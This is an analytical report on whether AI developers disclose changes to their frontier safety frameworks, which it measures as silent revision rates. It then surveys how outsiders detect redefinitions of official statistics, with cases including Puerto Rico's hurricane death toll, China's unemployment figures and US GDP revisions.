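In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, so stronger promises are possible. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that without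 changelogs outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. Much of the wording was also vague from the start. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept.

In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted undisclosed changes to the frameworks. Of the 43 framework files he collected from the twelve developers, nine were replacements that a developer had uploaded under an existing version label. Most of these changed only spelling or layout, but Meta's March 2025 replacement changed the scope of the whole framework and the trigger for withholding a model.

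He then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, looking for material changes, meaning those that alter a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. For each change, he asked what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision.

- A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.
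- It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance.
- It is silent if an account exists and does not identify the change at all.

If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI's revision had 42 material changes, of which 14 were partially announced and 10 were silent. The strict rate, which includes both groups, is 57% (24/42). The lenient rate, which includes only the silent changes, is 24% (10/42).

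| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI first to second | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
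| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft first to second | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver first to second | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Long explanations did little to reduce the share of changes left unannounced. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left two-thirds of the changes unannounced on the strict standard. DeepMind's account of version 3.1, with 358 words in six items, had the lowest share. Across the eight revisions, the share tended to fall as the number of separate items rose, though eight cases can't establish a pattern.

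The strict rate of 64% depends on which revisions are included. Zhu left out xAI's four revisions because the company published no account of them. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the rate to 71%. He also left out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, which score zero because every edit is visible. He traced one of these in full and found five material changes. If the other four each had about as many, including all five revisions would lower the rate to about 60%.

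### Do developers hide the changes that weaken their promises?

Across all twelve pairs, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and 230 of them (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those count as strengthenings, the 230 make up 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because a promise to pause and a promise to publish a summary count equally.

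On the strict standard, developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu's counts show where the difference comes from.

| Direction of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Developers were about as likely to say nothing about a weakening as about a strengthening. But when they weakened a commitment, they were much more likely to name the subject without saying which way the change went, as Microsoft did when it wrote of "adjusting" the frequency of its reviews. So on the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

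The strict gap would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if every change were independent. But changes within one revision are not independent, because the same people write the whole account. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which is better evidence, although some revisions had only two or four strengthenings to compare. Zhu does not infer an intention to conceal. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have built.

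The coding is the study's main weakness. Zhu, the only author, had a hypothesis to test, and he also wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the doubtful cases. No second person coded anything independently. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and other runs and versions of Claude carried out the reliability checks, although Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. Anthropic's two traced revisions came out in the middle of the range or better. This doesn't show that the coding was biased, but it doesn't rule that out.

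Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

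Zhu also re-examined the 249 commitments for which repeated runs had given different results from his. The strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting by section of a document instead of by commitment lowers the two rates to 49% and 20%. The safest reading is that developers fail to spell out about half or more of their material changes, while the share they do not mention at all is much less certain. There is no comparable figure for other industries, so nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually secretive.

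Zhu released the texts, the codes and the reasons for them, so a sceptic can recode the whole set.

### Thresholds that developers declared reached

Developers do sometimes report that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it declared Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began to release the model, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Also in September, Anthropic declared that it had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

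These declarations are evidence against the idea that developers will always find a way to stay below their thresholds, but neither one stopped a product from being released. OpenAI could restrict Astra's dangerous abilities and sell the rest, and the declaration also advertised how capable Astra was. Anthropic's policy required it to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which the company had introduced in May 2025, so reaching CB-1 added little to what it was already doing.

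This fits an argument that Williams and Freund report in favour of version 3.0. If crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very costly safeguards, a developer has a strong reason not to declare the crossing, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk. Lighter requirements make an honest declaration more likely but protect people less. Two cases cannot show how developers would behave if a crossing meant withdrawing a profitable model.

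### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can therefore avoid the risk of a fine by rewriting the commitment first and explaining why.

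In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must also add a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing, because a company can give a reason for a change without revealing what the change was. In its changelog, Microsoft attributed the "adjusting" of its review schedule to regulatory obligations, but did not disclose that reviews may now be half as frequent, at once every twelve months, which is also the EU's minimum frequency. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. There are too few revisions to determine the law's effect,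 but there is no sign that it reduced silent revision.

He proposes a duty to list every material change, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet most of this duty automatically. Without the redline for Anthropic's version 3.1, the written accounts did not fully announce two of the five material changes. But the redline did not state the direction of those two changes either, and a long redline can bury an important edit among dozens of trivial ones. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

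Readers also need the earlier versions of a document to check its changelog. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The first three were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu collected his files, so nobody could use the portal to check the changes Anthropic listed.

Requiring companies to publish a list of changes could encourage them to write vaguer promises, because it is harder to show that a vague promise has been weakened. It might also discourage them from correcting badly drawn thresholds. But complying would take little work, because a developer that knows its framework well enough to follow it should be able to say what it has changed. The AI Office could begin without any new law, since it already receives every update from the companies that signed the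 code and could compare the versions itself.

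## How redefinitions are detected and contested

AI developers left so many changes out of their changelogs that Zhu had to find them by comparing the frameworks commitment by commitment. Outsiders often have the same problem with official figures. They can look for a redefinition in the underlying records, someone else's measurements, patterns in the published numbers or old copies of the rules. Any of these tests can miss a change or raise a false alarm.

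### Recomputing the series

The most direct test is to calculate the metric for every date using the same definition. Suppose a town has 90 people in work and 10 who have looked for a job in the past year without finding one, so unemployment is 10%. The government then counts only people who have looked in the past four weeks. If four of the ten have not, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the workforce, and the rate falls to 6 in 96, or 6.3%. An analyst with the survey answers can add the four back and show that the rate under the old definition is still 10%.

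The statistician Kaiser Fung warns that a sudden change of definition breaks a time series and devalues all the earlier work (Fung (2025), in *Story-first governing*). Recalculating the series under a single definition can repair the break, but only if the records still exist and contain the data that definition requires. Argentina, for example, said it had destroyed some of its old GDP data. If the records are false, the recalculated figures will be false too. The choice of definition can also affect the trend, as it did for British child poverty, so it is safer to publish the series under both definitions.

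### Reconciling stocks and flows

Outsiders found the unreported removals from England's hospital waiting list by comparing changes in the list's size with the recorded numbers of cases joining and leaving it. The same check works for other totals, such as a country's population, if somebody recorded the additions and departures separately.

Census totals can be checked against earlier counts and records of births. In the 1970s the leader of the Central African Republic reportedly had a million people added to a census total of about two million, according to *The manipulation of official statistics*. A population growing by 2% a year takes some 20 years to grow by half, so such a check would have exposed the addition. The Soviet census of 1937 found too few people, which revealed deaths, largely from famine, that the state wanted to hide. Stalin's government suppressed the results and shot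 the men who had run the census, as the economist Justin Wolfers recounts in his newsletter, Platypus Economics.

As with the waiting list, a gap between the stock and the flows does not show what caused it. Someone who controls both sets of figures can also make them agree.

### An independent measure: deaths after Hurricane Maria

A measure that somebody else collects can expose a bad official figure, as online prices did in Argentina and the national NAEP tests did for American states. The outside measure has to cover nearly the same thing as the official figure, and the two should have agreed before the dispute.

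Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a US territory, on 20 September 2017. The island's government counted a death only if officials had attributed it to the storm, and its toll stood at 64. That rule can easily miss a patient who died because a power failure stopped their dialysis. Researchers can avoid judging individual cases by estimating excess mortality, the number of deaths after an event minus the number expected without it.

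Kishore, Marqués and colleagues did this in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, published in May 2018.

1. They visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died.
2. From the answers, they estimated a death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people a year between the hurricane and the end of December.
3. They compared this with the official rate for the same period of 2016, which was about 8.8.
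4. They applied the difference, about 5.5, to the whole population over those fifteen weeks, which gave 4,645 excess deaths.

The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the survey found few deaths. At about three people per household, the sample would have contained some 10,000 people and only about 40 deaths. Chance alone can shift that number by about 12 either way. About 25 of the 40 deaths would have happened without a hurricane, which leaves an excess of about 15 with the same uncertainty of 12.

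Harvard FXB (2018), the centre behind the survey, stressed in an FAQ for journalists and the public that nobody knew exactly how many people had died. But even the bottom of the survey's range was twelve times the official toll of 64, which was enough to show that the official toll was far too low.

The survey probably also missed some deaths, because people who lived alone and died left nobody to interview. Weather Underground reported that adjusting for household size raised the estimate to 5,740. Other estimates were much lower. MinnPost's *Puerto Rico's hurricane death toll may be 70 times higher* (2018) cites 1,052 from the *New York Times* and 1,084 from Pennsylvania State University.

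The Puerto Rican government had commissioned its own study from George Washington University, which reported in August 2018. The university's researchers used death registrations for the whole island rather than a sample, and they accounted for the many residents who had left. The government adopted their estimate of 2,975 as the official death toll.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
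|---|---|---|---|
| Original official count | From September 2017 | 64 | – |
| Household survey | 20 September to December 2017 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| Household survey, adjusted | 20 September to December 2017 | 5,740 | 1,506–9,889 |
| George Washington University | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |

Puerto Rico's official death toll from Hurricane Maria rose from 64 to 2,975 because the government redefined it. The first figure counted deaths that officials had linked to the storm one by one, while the second was a statistical estimate. The change made the government's record look far worse. President Trump objected that the new toll included people who had died of old age, but the estimate subtracts the deaths expected without the storm, including those from old age.

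The method's weak point is its baseline. At the 2016 rate, an island of 3.3 million people would have about 14,500 deaths in six months. If the researchers were wrong by 5% about how many people remained, the estimate would move by more than 700 deaths, which exceeds the width of the published interval.

### Results heaped at a threshold

When a reward depends on meeting a threshold, an analyst can compare the number of results just on either side of it. For example, a fire service might have an eight-minute limit for responding to calls. If nearby half-minute intervals each contain about 200 calls, but the one just under eight minutes contains 290 and the one just over contains 110, about 90 calls have probably moved across the limit. The test requires individual results, because a published pass rate doesn't show this cluster. The evidence is stronger if the cluster appeared only after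 the target was introduced.

A cluster of results just inside a threshold shows that people responded to the threshold, but not how. Dispatchers may have altered the recorded times, as some English ambulance services did, or crews may have driven faster as the eight-minute limit approached. The test also misses changes to the threshold itself, such as Oklahoma's lower cut scores, which did not alter any pupil's answers. Narrowly meeting a target once, as the NHS did with its interim waiting-time target, does not prove manipulation, but a long run of narrow successes would be suspicious.

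### China's steady unemployment rate

Some statistics arouse suspicion because they hardly change. In 2018 China began publishing a survey-based urban unemployment rate. The Hindustan Times notes that the rate was at least 5% but under 6% in 99 of the 115 months to July 2026. It never exceeded 6.2%, even in the pandemic, when American unemployment rose well above 10%. Since 2018 the government has also set an annual target for the rate, usually around 5.5%, which gives officials a reason to keep the rate near that level.

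Migration may be an innocent reason why the unemployment rate changes so little. The survey covers only cities, and many migrant workers who lose their jobs go back to the countryside. Suppose a city has 1,000 workers, 52 of them unemployed, and another 20 lose their jobs. If everyone stays, the rate rises from 5.2% to 7.2%. But if 18 of the unemployed return to their villages, 54 remain in a workforce of 982, and the rate is 5.5%. In good times, migrants arrive to look for work, which keeps the rate from falling.

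Andrew Batson, an analyst at the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics, thinks officials may be managing the survey rate to reduce its swings, though he concedes that nobody can prove it. He compares it with an older measure, the number of people who register as unemployed with local authorities, which rose almost 16% in 2025, to 12.7 million. China had made registration easier in 2020, but Batson knows of no rule change that would explain the later jump. His comparison suggests that the survey rate understates trouble in the labour market, but it fits manipulation and the migrant explanation equally well. Figures on how many migrants left the cities in weak months would help to distinguish between the two.

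### Comparing versions of a document

Comparing old and new versions of rules can also reveal redefinitions and weakened safeguards, but it requires a saved copy of the old version, which organisations often replace. The US Commerce Department includes the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. On 19 August 2026, the department issued a new scientific integrity policy without announcing it. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* revealed the change. The January 2025 version had barred officials from having findings "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", but the new version does not include this ban.

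Wolfers found the old version of the Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy in the Internet Archive and compared it with the new order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026). The old version mentioned "inappropriate influence" ten times and "political interference" four times, and the new order uses neither phrase. He also lists changes in enforcement. A full-time career official with scientific credentials used to oversee the policy, but the overseer can now be any senior employee and reports to the deputy secretary, a political appointee. The department used to have to publish a yearly report on complaints, whereas its agencies now report on them confidentially twice a year.

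The new order's legal effect depends on the text that remains, which a count of deleted phrases does not measure. Wolfers overstates the change when he writes that suppressing a finding for political reasons is now "fine". The order still prohibits falsification, which it defines to include omitting results so that the record is inaccurate, and it applies to political appointees. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary must go to the inspector general. A 2018 law and the "Trust Regulation" issued under it also remain in force. They require statistics to be free from undue influence and, as Wolfers acknowledges, bar the department from editing most statistical releases. His criticism of enforcement is better supported, because delaying a report or choosing a friendly reviewer may not count as falsification, and the public will no longer see the complaints.

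The ban may also have lapsed before the Commerce Department removed it. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to return to their January 2021 integrity policies until they wrote new ones, and the Interior Department did so, according to the USGS, its geological survey. If Commerce did the same, the ban had already not applied for fifteen months. The order also meant that Commerce had to write a new policy anyway, which weakens the evidence from timing. The new policy came a day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report claiming that non-citizens had voted in 2020, and Robert Santos, a former head of the bureau, thinks the department may have changed the policy to fit the report.

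### Counting which way the changes go

Critics sometimes list an organisation's redefinitions and count how many improved its number. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, ten changes would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations of outcomes. At least nine changes help in 11 of these (ten with exactly nine and one with all ten), a chance of about 1%.

A result like this rules out luck fairly well, but it doesn't prove a motive, because honest corrections often move a metric in a predictable direction. For example, using benefit records lowered measured poverty in Britain, and correcting answers raised scores on FrontierMath.

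The list of changes can also mislead. Journalists notice flattering changes more than unflattering ones, so whoever compiles the list has to collect all the changes before checking whether each one flatters the figure. Ten changes from one reform are closer to one observation than to ten. Anyone who tests a hundred honest agencies should expect one to fail by chance.

The test also often misses moderate bias. If an agency's changes help it 70% of the time, there is only about a 15% chance that nine or more out of ten changes will help it.

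### Insiders, auditors and courts

Insiders can provide evidence of why someone changed a rule, which no statistical test can, as Sam Adams did over Vietnam. In September 2020 senior experts at the Census Bureau wrote to the Commerce Department that political appointees had "an unusually high degree of engagement in technical matters", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Political Officials Interfered with Scientific Processes in 2020 Census*. Speaking out can damage a career. In 2005 the head of the US justice statistics bureau refused to cut findings on police stops. He lost his post and spent the last six months of his career in a lower one.

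Some insiders resign, as Marc Rosenblum, who ran the statistics office at the Department of Homeland Security, did in July 2026. In Malleck's *The Statistician in Charge of Immigration Data Under Trump Quit This Summer*, he said the department had greatly reduced its public reporting. He also said the administration's agenda was far outside his values, so he is not a neutral witness. But others had noticed that data were coming out more slowly.

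Auditors can demand records that outsiders never see, as New York's comptroller did with nursing-home deaths, but they need independence from the people they audit. In November 2026 Trump's nominee to head the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office. The GAO had repeatedly found that office's spending freezes unlawful. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that Ueland told senators he was not a "stooge" and that more than 20 former inspectors general opposed him.

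Freedom-of-information requests obtained Oklahoma's new cut scores and, after a lawsuit, New York's figures on hospital deaths. Such requests work only if someone knows what to ask for. Courts can enforce a contract or a duty to publish, but they are slow, as the holders of Argentina's GDP-linked securities found.

### Codes and regulators

The United Nations adopted its Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. One principle requires statistical agencies to choose their methods "according to strictly professional considerations", as *Can the fundamental principles of official statistics and the political process co-exist?* quotes it. A minister who orders an agency to change a definition to improve a number would breach this principle. But the UN checks compliance only once every ten years, by asking governments to assess themselves.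 *The manipulation of official statistics* also points out that the principles never mention professional independence.

The European Union made independence the first principle of its statistics code in 2005, after it emerged that Greece had misreported its deficits. The code still lets politicians see some figures before the public does.

Britain has had a statistics code since 2009 and a regulator to apply it. The code's 2018 edition gives an organisation's chief statistician sole authority over methods and the timing of releases. The Office for Statistics Regulation, part of the UK Statistics Authority, decides which figures deserve official accreditation. The UK Statistics Authority also corrects ministers in public. In August 2026 it ruled that departments had been "incorrect" to claim a £270 billion increase in defence spending over the parliament, according to Civil Service World's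 *Stats watchdog* (2026).

The regulator can't fine anyone or force a minister to withdraw a claim, so it depends on embarrassment, which works best on a government that minds being corrected. It can also act before a dispute starts. For example, its advice led to the use of benefit records in the poverty figures.

### The American agencies in 2025 and 2026

American statisticians have codes and laws but no regulator of this kind, and their position has weakened since President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the labour statistics commissioner, on 1 August 2025. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* records that he believed her agency's figures were "rigged", but he gave no evidence. Her successor, Brett Matsumoto, is not an obvious loyalist. He is an inflation specialist who had joined the bureau in 2015, and the Senate approved him by 51–47 a year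 after the dismissal (Mutikani (2026), *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the methods that the Census Bureau and BEA may use to protect people's privacy in published data. Data users complain in APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order will mean less privacy, less usable data or both. It has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a major source of local figures. Whatever the order's merits, the UN principles leave choices of method to statisticians, and a department headed by a politician made this one. The agencies also face staff losses and budget cuts, according to Brookings' *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (2026).

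In *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn't*, Wolfers (2026) finds "absolutely no evidence" that the agencies have published fake numbers, except in the Census Bureau's voting report. He expects career staff to go on measuring honestly, but warns about what the new rules would allow later.

The next dispute concerned an ordinary revision. On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterm elections, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. On 25 November it raised the figure to 4.3%. *Trump demands investigation into GDP data revisions* (Brown, 2026) reports that Trump, whose party had lost both houses of Congress, called the first figure "FAKE" and demanded an investigation.

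BEA had announced both dates in advance, along with a third estimate due on 23 December. Nearly a third of the revision came from software prices, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised only in November, according to Platypus Economics' *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*. BEA could not have used the revised prices before the election. The new estimate raises output at the end of the quarter by 22 cents for every $100 of output at the start.

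However, the revision was large by recent standards. IBTimes UK's *Trump Accuses His Own Officials of a 'Purposeful' GDP Error* reports that Reuters found at least four revisions of nearly a point or more in the past 25 years, which could be as few as 4% of quarters. Wolfers calls this revision ordinary, counting 32 at least as big in the previous 239 quarters (13%), but his data start in 1965.

Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, proposed his own direction test in RealClearPolitics' *Hassett* (2026), saying the government should look for "partisan patterns" in revisions around elections. He mentions that job figures from President Biden's term were revised down after Trump took office. With the GDP revision, that makes two cases that fit his theory. If revisions were equally likely to go up or down, two would both fit it by chance a quarter of the time, and he chose these cases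 after seeing the results.

Wolfers found that revisions scatter around zero, but he did not separate the quarters before elections from the rest, so it is still fair to ask whether pre-election estimates favour one party. A proper test would take the last growth estimate before each of the roughly 30 federal elections since 1965 and record which party the later revision would have helped. If revisions were neutral, 20 or more of 30 would favour a given party only about 5% of the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps the original estimates, so outside economists could run the test without an investigation of BEA's staff.
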